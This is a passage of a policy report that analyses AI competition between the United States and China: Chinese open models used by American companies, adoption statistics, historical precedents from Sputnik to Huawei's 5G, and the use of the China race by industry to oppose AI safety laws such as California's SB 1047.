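Supporters of the stack disagree about whether it should include sales to China. Krishnan argued that selling American chips there takes revenue from Huawei and slows its development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected that even older chips improve Chinese models, which then compete with American models around the world.

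Beijing's behaviour supports Amodei's side. The Chinese government told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that sales will keep China dependent. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, finds that self-reliance is still Beijing's top goal. Arcesati expects China to use foreign chips for its most advanced tasks while Huawei catches up, and to steer other data centres towards Chinese chips. Chinese companies would then benefit from American chips without giving up their own.

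The argument is stronger for third countries, which mostly can't build a stack of their own. But even they can combine layers from different suppliers. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can run a free Chinese model on Nvidia chips in servers rented from Amazon. China then gains market share as measured by tokens, but most of the money goes to America and little or none to China. CSIS reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure.

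Standards may become more important for machines than for chatbots. In March 2026, China's industry ministry set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots and released a first national system of them, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. If Chinese companies come to dominate exports of these robots, foreign suppliers may have to make parts that fit them.

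### Chinese models inside American companies

Chinese models have already spread widely in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated for seven months, looking closely at three American companies. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer worked it out.

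The committees called these cases illustrative, but other figures suggest they aren't unusual. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites figures from the investigation showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

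Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this with the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid to remove it. The two chairmen argue that Beijing gives models away on purpose. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and the chairmen think the second stage has begun. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

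China would have less leverage over these companies than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer and have no contract that one could cancel. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. If Beijing stopped all new releases, DoorDash would still have working models while it looked for replacements.

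That is DoorDash's own estimate, and a company under investigation has reason to play down its dependence. The chairmen are also right that models are harder to trace than radio masts. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere's customers discovered. Many companies may not know that they use Chinese AI, which would leave them unable to plan for losing it.

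The users also benefit, or they wouldn't use these models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by China's state-run *Global Times* in August after the committees had asked DoorDash for documents, quotes Chinese industry experts who warn that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The economics are sound, although the newspaper has an obvious interest. According to the committees, leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and keep going with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. When Airbnb runs one of their models free of charge, Chinese taxpayers and investors are subsidising an American company. American data-labelling firms also reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

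A subsidy like this becomes harmful if it drives out American competitors and Chinese companies then raise their prices. They can't raise the price of a model that people have already downloaded, but they could stop releasing new ones or charge for them. American customers could turn to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are in no danger of disappearing, but they would probably pay more and couldn't adapt a closed model as freely. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes American companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. So the likely loss is cheap, adaptable models, which would seriously hurt some start-ups, but much less than losing access to AI would.

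Using Chinese AI also creates security risks, and companies may ignore part of them because they don't bear all the harm themselves. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that firms will always neglect security to save money at the start. If Airbnb's model leaked data, its guests would suffer too. The chairmen's most dramatic example, however, has little to do with which models companies install. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker could have used the same tool even if no bank had ever adopted Chinese AI.

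### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued to the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023 that the best models matter less to an economy than most people assume. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to make new breakthroughs, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. He argues that diffusion capacity is the better guide to long-term growth. The two often go together, since the inventor of a technology has a head start in using it, but a country can be strong in one and weak in the other.

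Most rich countries get the bulk of their technology from abroad. Ding cites an estimate that foreign knowledge accounted for 93 percent of their growth in total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If most of a country's productivity growth comes from foreign inventions, being second to invent something is not a great handicap, provided the country adopts it quickly.

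In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding also drew on the history of Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union. Germany led the world in chemistry and several other new industries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the largest industrial power as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding's contrasting example is the Soviet Union, which produced impressive science after the Second World War but whose factories were slow to take up new methods. Western observers paid too little attention to this slow adoption and overestimated the country's technological strength as a result.

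The Soviet case is persuasive, but the German one is less so. The United States also had more land, more coal and a much larger home market than Germany, and a handful of great powers is too small a sample to separate these causes.

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit" too. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly comparison of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. China also ranked 83rd in an index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places behind America. Only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 American ones.

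Some of this evidence was already old in 2023. The digital index was from 2017, and the comparison of how many firms used cloud computing was from 2018. Ding also repeated his view that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models, but Epoch AI later measured the average gap since 2023 at seven months. If Ding's theory is right, though, this mistake matters less than it seems, because a country can close the gap in models and still be slow to use them.

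Chang, an analyst who had studied China's efforts to build artificial general intelligence, accepted much the same premise in a 2023 statement to the Senate but drew the opposite conclusion. Chang argued that China "doesn't need to be at the cutting edge to win", since it could follow closely and apply what others had discovered. Ding and Chang disagree about whether China is good at applying technology, which surveys can measure.

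### Who uses AI more?

CSIS collected three surveys of AI use and found that the leading country depends on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| AI use among those surveyed (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
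| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3%, or 57.9 million | 15.4%, or 150.4 million |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

Microsoft's figures fit Ding's view best, since working-age Americans were about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as working-age Chinese people. The 2024 survey contradicts it, although more American than Chinese organisations said they had fully built AI into their work. China has a large lead in factory robots, but it also has far more factory workers, and many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use no modern AI. American companies still use cloud computing more, which makes it easier for them to adopt new models.

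These numbers show neither the broad deficit that Ding described in 2023 nor a Chinese lead. CSIS adds that some American adoption consists of companies like Airbnb using Chinese models, so even if the US clearly led in AI use, some of that use would involve Chinese technology.

AI adoption can also be widespread but very shallow. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that American firms are taking up AI rapidly but that most use it lightly or not at all. The four Federal Reserve economists judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion using a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.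 Furman sees some signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

Most of AI's economic gains would therefore be still to come. If AI eventually raised output by 10 percent in a country that used it well and by 5 percent in a country that adopted it slowly, the difference would be about eight times the 0.6 percent that Furman attributes to the boom so far. The 10 and 5 percent figures are only illustrative, but they show why slow adoption could cost the United States far more than falling behind China in building models.

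### Are both countries in the same race?

China's published plans emphasize using AI far more than building the most capable model. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, launched the AI Plus initiative to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (State Council, 2025) set targets of more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

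The targets apply to AI agents and "smart terminal devices", which include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches, though readers often take them to mean that 70 percent of the economy will run on AI. China could make much of the required progress as people replace their phones. Arcesati reads the numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, and thinks output per worker would be a better measure of success. Many of the local governments that must carry out the plan are short of money, and many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

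The signals do reach local officials. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open-source, according to American Affairs. It pays five times as much for AI products that factories and heavy industry can use.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, continues in this direction. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing practical uses. Observers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI and other fields. Chen's Caixin commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country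 with so many strong models.

The plan calls on the country to "explore development paths" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a national policy document of real consequence. A single phrase in a long list of technologies is weak evidence of a crash programme, but it shows that the government hasn't ruled out pursuing AGI.

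Some Chinese laboratories are much more explicit about pursuing AGI. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have both said that their mission is to reach AGI by making language models larger, and Liang Wenfeng has named it as DeepSeek's aim. The state is now helping to fund this work. DeepSeek has accepted money from state-backed investors, and the House committees found state support behind other leading developers. Those investors may mainly want useful products, but their money helps pay to train the same models that the laboratories hope will lead to AGI.

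Xi Jinping's statements don't settle the matter. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he stressed both self-reliance in core technologies and practical applications. Arcesati thinks Xi "wants it all": new industries, Chinese-made chips and old factories that run better with AI. American Affairs similarly concludes that the central government hasn't yet chosen one path and is supporting several, and adds that party officials may be starting to take superintelligence seriously.

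China is therefore competing with the United States both to build the best AI models and to make the most use of AI. This weakens the idea that China has no interest in the frontier. It also means the United States could keep the best models and still fall behind economically.

### The lesson of electric cars

Americans who fear a Chinese lead in AI often point to electric cars, an industry in which China wasted a great deal of money and then came to lead the world. American Affairs argues that China is using the same method in AI. According to the journal, China became a peer of the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and Americans who take comfort in having slightly better AI models are setting themselves up to be surprised again.

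Leading the electric-vehicle industry hasn't made Chinese companies rich, however. CSIS reports that the sector's total profits in China fell 33 percent between 2017 and 2024, as subsidised firms competed for the same customers. The price of using Chinese AI models has fallen even more steeply. If AI follows the same pattern, buyers, including Americans, will get much of the benefit of a Chinese lead.

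Cars and AI models also affect jobs differently. When a driver buys a BYD instead of a Ford, Ford loses a sale, and its factories and suppliers eventually lose work. When Airbnb downloads Qwen, an American developer may lose a customer, but Airbnb still runs the model in the United States, using rented American servers and its own engineers. Few American towns depend on making language models the way some depend on making cars.

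The comparison fits robots and other AI-equipped machines much better. Making them requires factories and long supply chains, which take years to rebuild once they have moved abroad, and China already makes batteries, motors and other parts in enormous numbers. American factories would gain from buying cheap Chinese robots, much as Airbnb gains from using Qwen, but American robot makers would face the same kind of competition as carmakers do now, whichever country had the best language model.

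## What happened when the United States answered a rival's investment before?

The United States has responded to rivals' technology programmes before, with mixed results. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress paid for research and education that stayed useful for decades. The "missile gap" that alarmed Washington over the next four years didn't exist. Japan's state AI project of the 1980s disappointed its backers, and so did the larger programme the United States started in response. American officials were right that the Chinese company Huawei would lead in 5G equipment but wrong about what would follow.

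### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans feared that Soviet science had overtaken theirs, and that a country able to launch a satellite could also send a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The description of DeepSeek's R1 as "AI's Sputnik moment" refers to that shock.

Some of the evidence was very good. Anyone with a radio could hear Sputnik, and less than six weeks before its launch the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). But according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, the missile made a poor weapon. It needed massive infrastructure, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location. Soviet engineers had been working towards the missile since soon after the Second World War, with help from captured German scientists, so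 Sputnik was a trailing indicator of about a decade of investment.

Within a year of Sputnik, Congress and President Eisenhower created the civilian space agency NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. According to NASA, Eisenhower was at first unenthusiastic about a civilian space agency. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 offered cheap loans to undergraduates and three-year fellowships to several thousand graduate students. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that funding for the National Science Foundation tripled right after Sputnik and was 12 times its earlier level by 1968.

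Much of this had little to do with satellites. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the previous three Congresses, but they all died in the House. STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of National Defense Education Act* recounts that a Senate committee clerk sent the chairman a memo reminding him of this on the day Sputnik first orbited. Supporters then presented education as defence, and the National Defense Education Act passed.

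The Soviet lead in launching satellites was real but short, and NASA landed astronauts on the Moon less than 11 years after the agency opened. DARPA later built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A Senate history page, reproduced by Time.Graphics, partly credits the student loans for the growth in college enrolment from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. The baby boom must explain much of that growth, but the loans would have been worthwhile even without Sputnik.

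### The missile gap

In November 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The United States was due to have 65 by 1961. If the forecast was right, a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number's origin in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because American studies suggested that the Soviets would need that many to hit their presumed targets. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built planes in batches of ten, but CIA analysts then found tail numbers ending in 0 to 4 and none ending in 5 to 9. This meant that the batches were of five, and the bomber forecast collapsed. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts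 essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the rest of their reasoning.

A later estimate, approved in February 1960, was more careful but had the same weakness. Its foreword, in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, states that the critical feature was a judgement about Soviet goals, based partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would require. In an essay that Bird and Bird also reprint, CIA historians later set the forecasts beside the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

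| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

There had been signs that forecasts of Soviet missile deployment were too high. A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but they had carried out only 25 by late August. In February 1960 a CIA analyst reported that nobody had identified a single ICBM launch site. The Air Force, whose own missile budget depended on the threat, replied that the other agencies were missing the evidence. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the missile maker Convair, heard in 1958 that the CIA had counted just six tests. He reasoned that a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles must have carried out more, so he wrongly doubted the count instead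 of the forecast. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts of mass production added to the error, because CIA analysts accepted them as fact.

The government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It also paid for better information. Eisenhower approved a CIA spy satellite in February 1958, and the 14th attempt, in August 1960, was the first to work. It brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, then told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing.

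In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Even that was too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 proved about right. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The missile gap had favoured the United States since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959.

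### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge as well as calculate. The project is the closest of these precedents to the present case because it was a state AI programme. According to an evaluator's report published by AIST, a Japanese research institute, it was also meant to refute accusations that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

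Many Americans feared that Japan would pull ahead in advanced computing. They had little evidence beyond the announcement and Japan's success in other industries. An American paper from the period, available from the Nautilus Institute (2012), cites that success as a reason to worry, but adds that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the field.

American companies pooled some of their research in a consortium called MCC, and DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already believed that advances in chips, computer design and AI could together produce intelligent machines. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history, describe how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied this vision to fears of Japan, which worried many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. DARPA's *Strategic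 Computing* (1983), the original plan, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It promised self-driving military vehicles, a computer assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Kahn thought it was foolish to promise specific uses so early, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, but Cooper knew such promises would help sell the programme.

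The Japanese budget figure comes from Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, and the description of the machines comes from the IPSJ Computer Museum.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 |
| Budget | 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) | $1.0 billion |
| Goal | Computers for "knowledge information processing" | Machine intelligence, with military uses |
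| Result | Five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors | Better parallel computers and research facilities, but no machine intelligence |

The Japanese project had some technical success. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the "enormous gains" it had shown from running many processors at once. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, according to a New York Times article that Watkins excerpts. But it didn't take Japan past the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

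Roland and Shiman give the American response only part of the credit, alongside MCC, Microsoft, the chip makers and Hollywood's demand for computer graphics. They also report that some of the programme's supporters thought Japan was already on the wrong path before the United States responded.

DARPA never got the vehicle or the pilot's assistant it had promised. One of the most useful results was MOSIS, a less glamorous service that let university researchers have their own chip designs made, as engineers in industry could. DARPA had started it before the initiative, and it would have been useful whatever Japan did. Networking joined the programme only in the late 1980s. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no money while DARPA spent huge sums on AI.

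### Huawei and 5G

The fear over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was better supported by evidence. Huawei's revenue had grown from about $28 billion in 2009 to $107 billion in 2018, while its European competitors Ericsson and Nokia had shrunk. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that the United States had no company that could securely supply a whole 5G network. American carriers also lacked the most useful radio frequencies, many of which the Pentagon used, and were trying to use higher ones instead, which walls and leaves easily block. In Sacramento, Verizon's first 150 or so base stations could serve only about 6 percent of homes in the areas tested.

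Medin and Louie (2019) argued in *The 5G Ecosystem*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, that the first country to build a new kind of network also gets the industries that depend on it. The United States had built fast 4G networks early, and Apple, Google, Facebook and Netflix had then spread across the world. They wrote that China was on track to repeat this with 5G, and that Chinese apps and services were "likely to become dominant" even if America kept them out. Quartz's *China is rolling out a 5G network faster than anyone else* reported that President Trump called 5G "a race America must win". Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI, called America's position a "national emergency", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's 5G Challenge to the US Is for the Future* (2020).

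Washington restricted Huawei at home and pressed other countries to do the same. According to an Aspen Institute account, intelligence officials visited allied governments with a slide deck on the dangers. Some countries listened, but many poorer ones bought Chinese equipment anyway. Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026) argue in *America Lost the 5G Race* that the bans came too late and that Washington had no affordable alternative to offer. Two of them are former cybersecurity and technology officials, one from the Biden administration and one from Trump's.

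The forecast about equipment was largely right. Huawei still has almost a third of the world market for telecom equipment, though its share is no longer growing (TelecomTV, *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*). Ericsson leads outside China in equipment for mobile networks (Tomás, 2026, *Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says*).

The forecast about services did not come true. TikTok has been hugely successful abroad, but Chinese companies haven't displaced Google, Apple or Meta across most of the world. CSIS's *Can Telephones Race?* had argued that America wasn't losing, because 5G networks needed American technology and the country was strong in chips, software and apps. Medin and Louie may have overstated the importance of being first. In their own historical account, Finland had a comprehensive 4G network before the United States did, but Finland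 didn't produce a company like Google as a result.

### What made a response worth the money

During the missile gap debate, analysts estimated what the Soviets would need and treated that estimate as evidence of what they were building. Congress made a similar mistake when it took Japan's plan as a sign of Japan's ability. The State Council's 2030 goal and the target size of a Chinese guidance fund likewise show what China plans to do. Chip output and tests of released models are more like the satellite photographs, because they show something that exists.

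However, good measurements don't guarantee a good forecast. Huawei's market share in 2019 was real, but it was little help in predicting who would write the apps. A Chinese lead in AI models would be similarly weak evidence about which country's factories and offices will use AI best.

Waiting for good evidence can also be dangerous. The spy satellite took two and a half years to work, and if the Air Force's forecast had been right, doing nothing in the meantime might have left American bombers exposed. The sensible course was to pay for better information and, until it arrived, favour spending that would be worthwhile whichever forecast was right. Student loans and research grants easily met that standard, but a dozen simultaneous weapons programmes were harder to defend once the Soviet force turned out to be so small.

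Alarm about a rival can still be useful in politics. Proposals for education funding had failed repeatedly before Sputnik, and Kahn might not have got his billion dollars without alarm about Japan. But alarm also helped win support for the weapons programmes, so answering a rival is no evidence that a proposal is good.

Four famous cases can't prove much. The United States stayed ahead or recovered in most of them, but nobody knows how they would have ended if it had responded less strongly.

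### Where AI is different

AI is advancing much faster than any of these technologies did. The missile gap took four years to settle, and a new generation of mobile networks arrives about once a decade. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would double 13 times in four years. A government that waited four years for certainty would be judging models that were no longer in use.

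On the other hand, evidence of a rival's capabilities arrives faster in AI than it did in the missile race. The United States could not test Soviet missiles, but American researchers can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it the same day. Krejsa and colleagues note that competition in AI is also more visible than it was in 5G. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself, however, officials cannot test it and are closer to the CIA's position in 1958.

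The largest difference today is that companies provide most of the money. After Sputnik, the government could change the course of American science by tripling one agency's budget. In 2026, the four biggest American technology spenders plan to spend up to about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the Strategic Computing Initiative's entire ten-year budget in about 12 hours, ignoring inflation. Federal money can still matter in areas that companies neglect, such as basic research and education, but it would barely change the total. The government has more influence over what companies may build, sell and release, so the debate about China is often about rules rather than budgets, which were the main issue after Sputnik.

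## Has the race with China been used to argue for weaker safeguards?

Yes. Since at least 2018, American technology companies, investors and officials have cited competition with China when opposing rules on privacy, monopolies and AI safety. The argument has influenced the White House more than Congress or the states. President Trump rescinded Biden's safety rules and made winning the race the aim of federal policy. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models. The race has also been a reason for government control. In 2026 the Trump administration sought access to new models before their release, and it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them temporarily.

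### Facebook, privacy and monopoly

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch warned against overregulation and asked which new laws would help. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg suggested that companies should explain simply how they use data and give people control over it. He supported "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American companies still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

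The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, cites this remark as a warning against consent requirements. That reading is harsher than the transcript supports, since Zuckerberg had just endorsed such requirements. He also told another senator that Facebook would offer European-style privacy controls everywhere, whatever Congress decided.

Zuckerberg's private notes were blunter. An Associated Press photograph shows the answer he had prepared in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

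Other companies soon used the same defence. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four House antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in arguing against a federal privacy bill. None of these bills became law, though most bills fail and China was only one of the objections.

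AI Now challenges the argument by pointing out that China was prosecuting its own companies Alibaba and Tencent for anticompetitive behaviour at the time, and was writing data protection laws while the United States had no general federal one. President Biden also rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 order, in which he said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

### California's SB 1047

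In 2024 the argument moved to AI safety. SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan and review it every year, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones.

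The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers.

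The firm was right that Chinese companies were catching up, as DeepSeek's R1 showed less than six months later. Its warning that developers would leave California for other states and countries, including China, was weaker, because the companies it named had moved or expanded to Texas and North Carolina. A developer that moves to Austin takes jobs and tax revenue from California without helping China.

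OpenAI made a narrower case in a letter to Wiener. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China" (OpenAI (2024)). Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). His office also pointed to two national security experts who supported it (Digital Insurance, *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*). Kwon's argument would have been stronger if Congress had been about to pass a similar law. Without one, defeating the state bill meant that neither government required the tests.

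Opponents also objected to the bill's vague language, its effect on start-ups and open models, and the risk that a developer would be liable for what its customers did (Fortune, 2024). Prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, publicly opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his veto message doesn't mention China (Newsom, 2024). His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He explicitly rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. Nothing in his explanation suggests that China decided the matter, though the lobbying may still have influenced him.

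### The fight over state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan by asking for preemption, which means that federal law or policy would override state law. It wanted to neutralise any benefit that China might gain from American companies having to follow "overly burdensome state laws", a phrase quoted by The Washington Times (2025). State legislatures were considering more than 781 AI bills at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

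In a public summary of its submission for the US AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation, counted more than 30 references to China in the full submission and found one in every policy proposal, including those for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. TechTarget reported that Google also asked for preemption of state rules on frontier AI. The Action Plan, released in July 2025, gave the companies part of what they wanted by threatening to withhold AI funding from some states.

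The House had meanwhile passed a budget bill with a much stronger measure, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, promoted a version in the Senate that put states' internet grants at risk. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that when Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European style regulations". The head of a technology trade association called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements supporting it warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

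The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had abandoned a compromise with Cruz. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and others worried about the internet grants. Maria Cantwell, Blackburn's main Democratic partner, had said at a hearing in May that "we want to win against China". After the vote, she said Congress couldn't "just run over good state consumer protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). So the moratorium failed even though senators on both sides accepted that there was a race.

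The next month, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules on their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if such rules had held back California's aerospace industry.

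Lehane weakened that comparison in the same letter by writing that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that OpenAI intended to sign it. If OpenAI could accept those duties in Europe and still compete with China, the duties themselves can't have been the main problem. Complying with several overlapping sets of rules would still be a real problem, but a much smaller one than losing a race.

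In December 2025 Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and states have continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, has been in force since January 2026. New York has opened registration for developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

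### Money for elections

The companies have also made this argument to voters. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that the super PAC raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two committees, one for California and one for candidates in other state elections. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China. The group's chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

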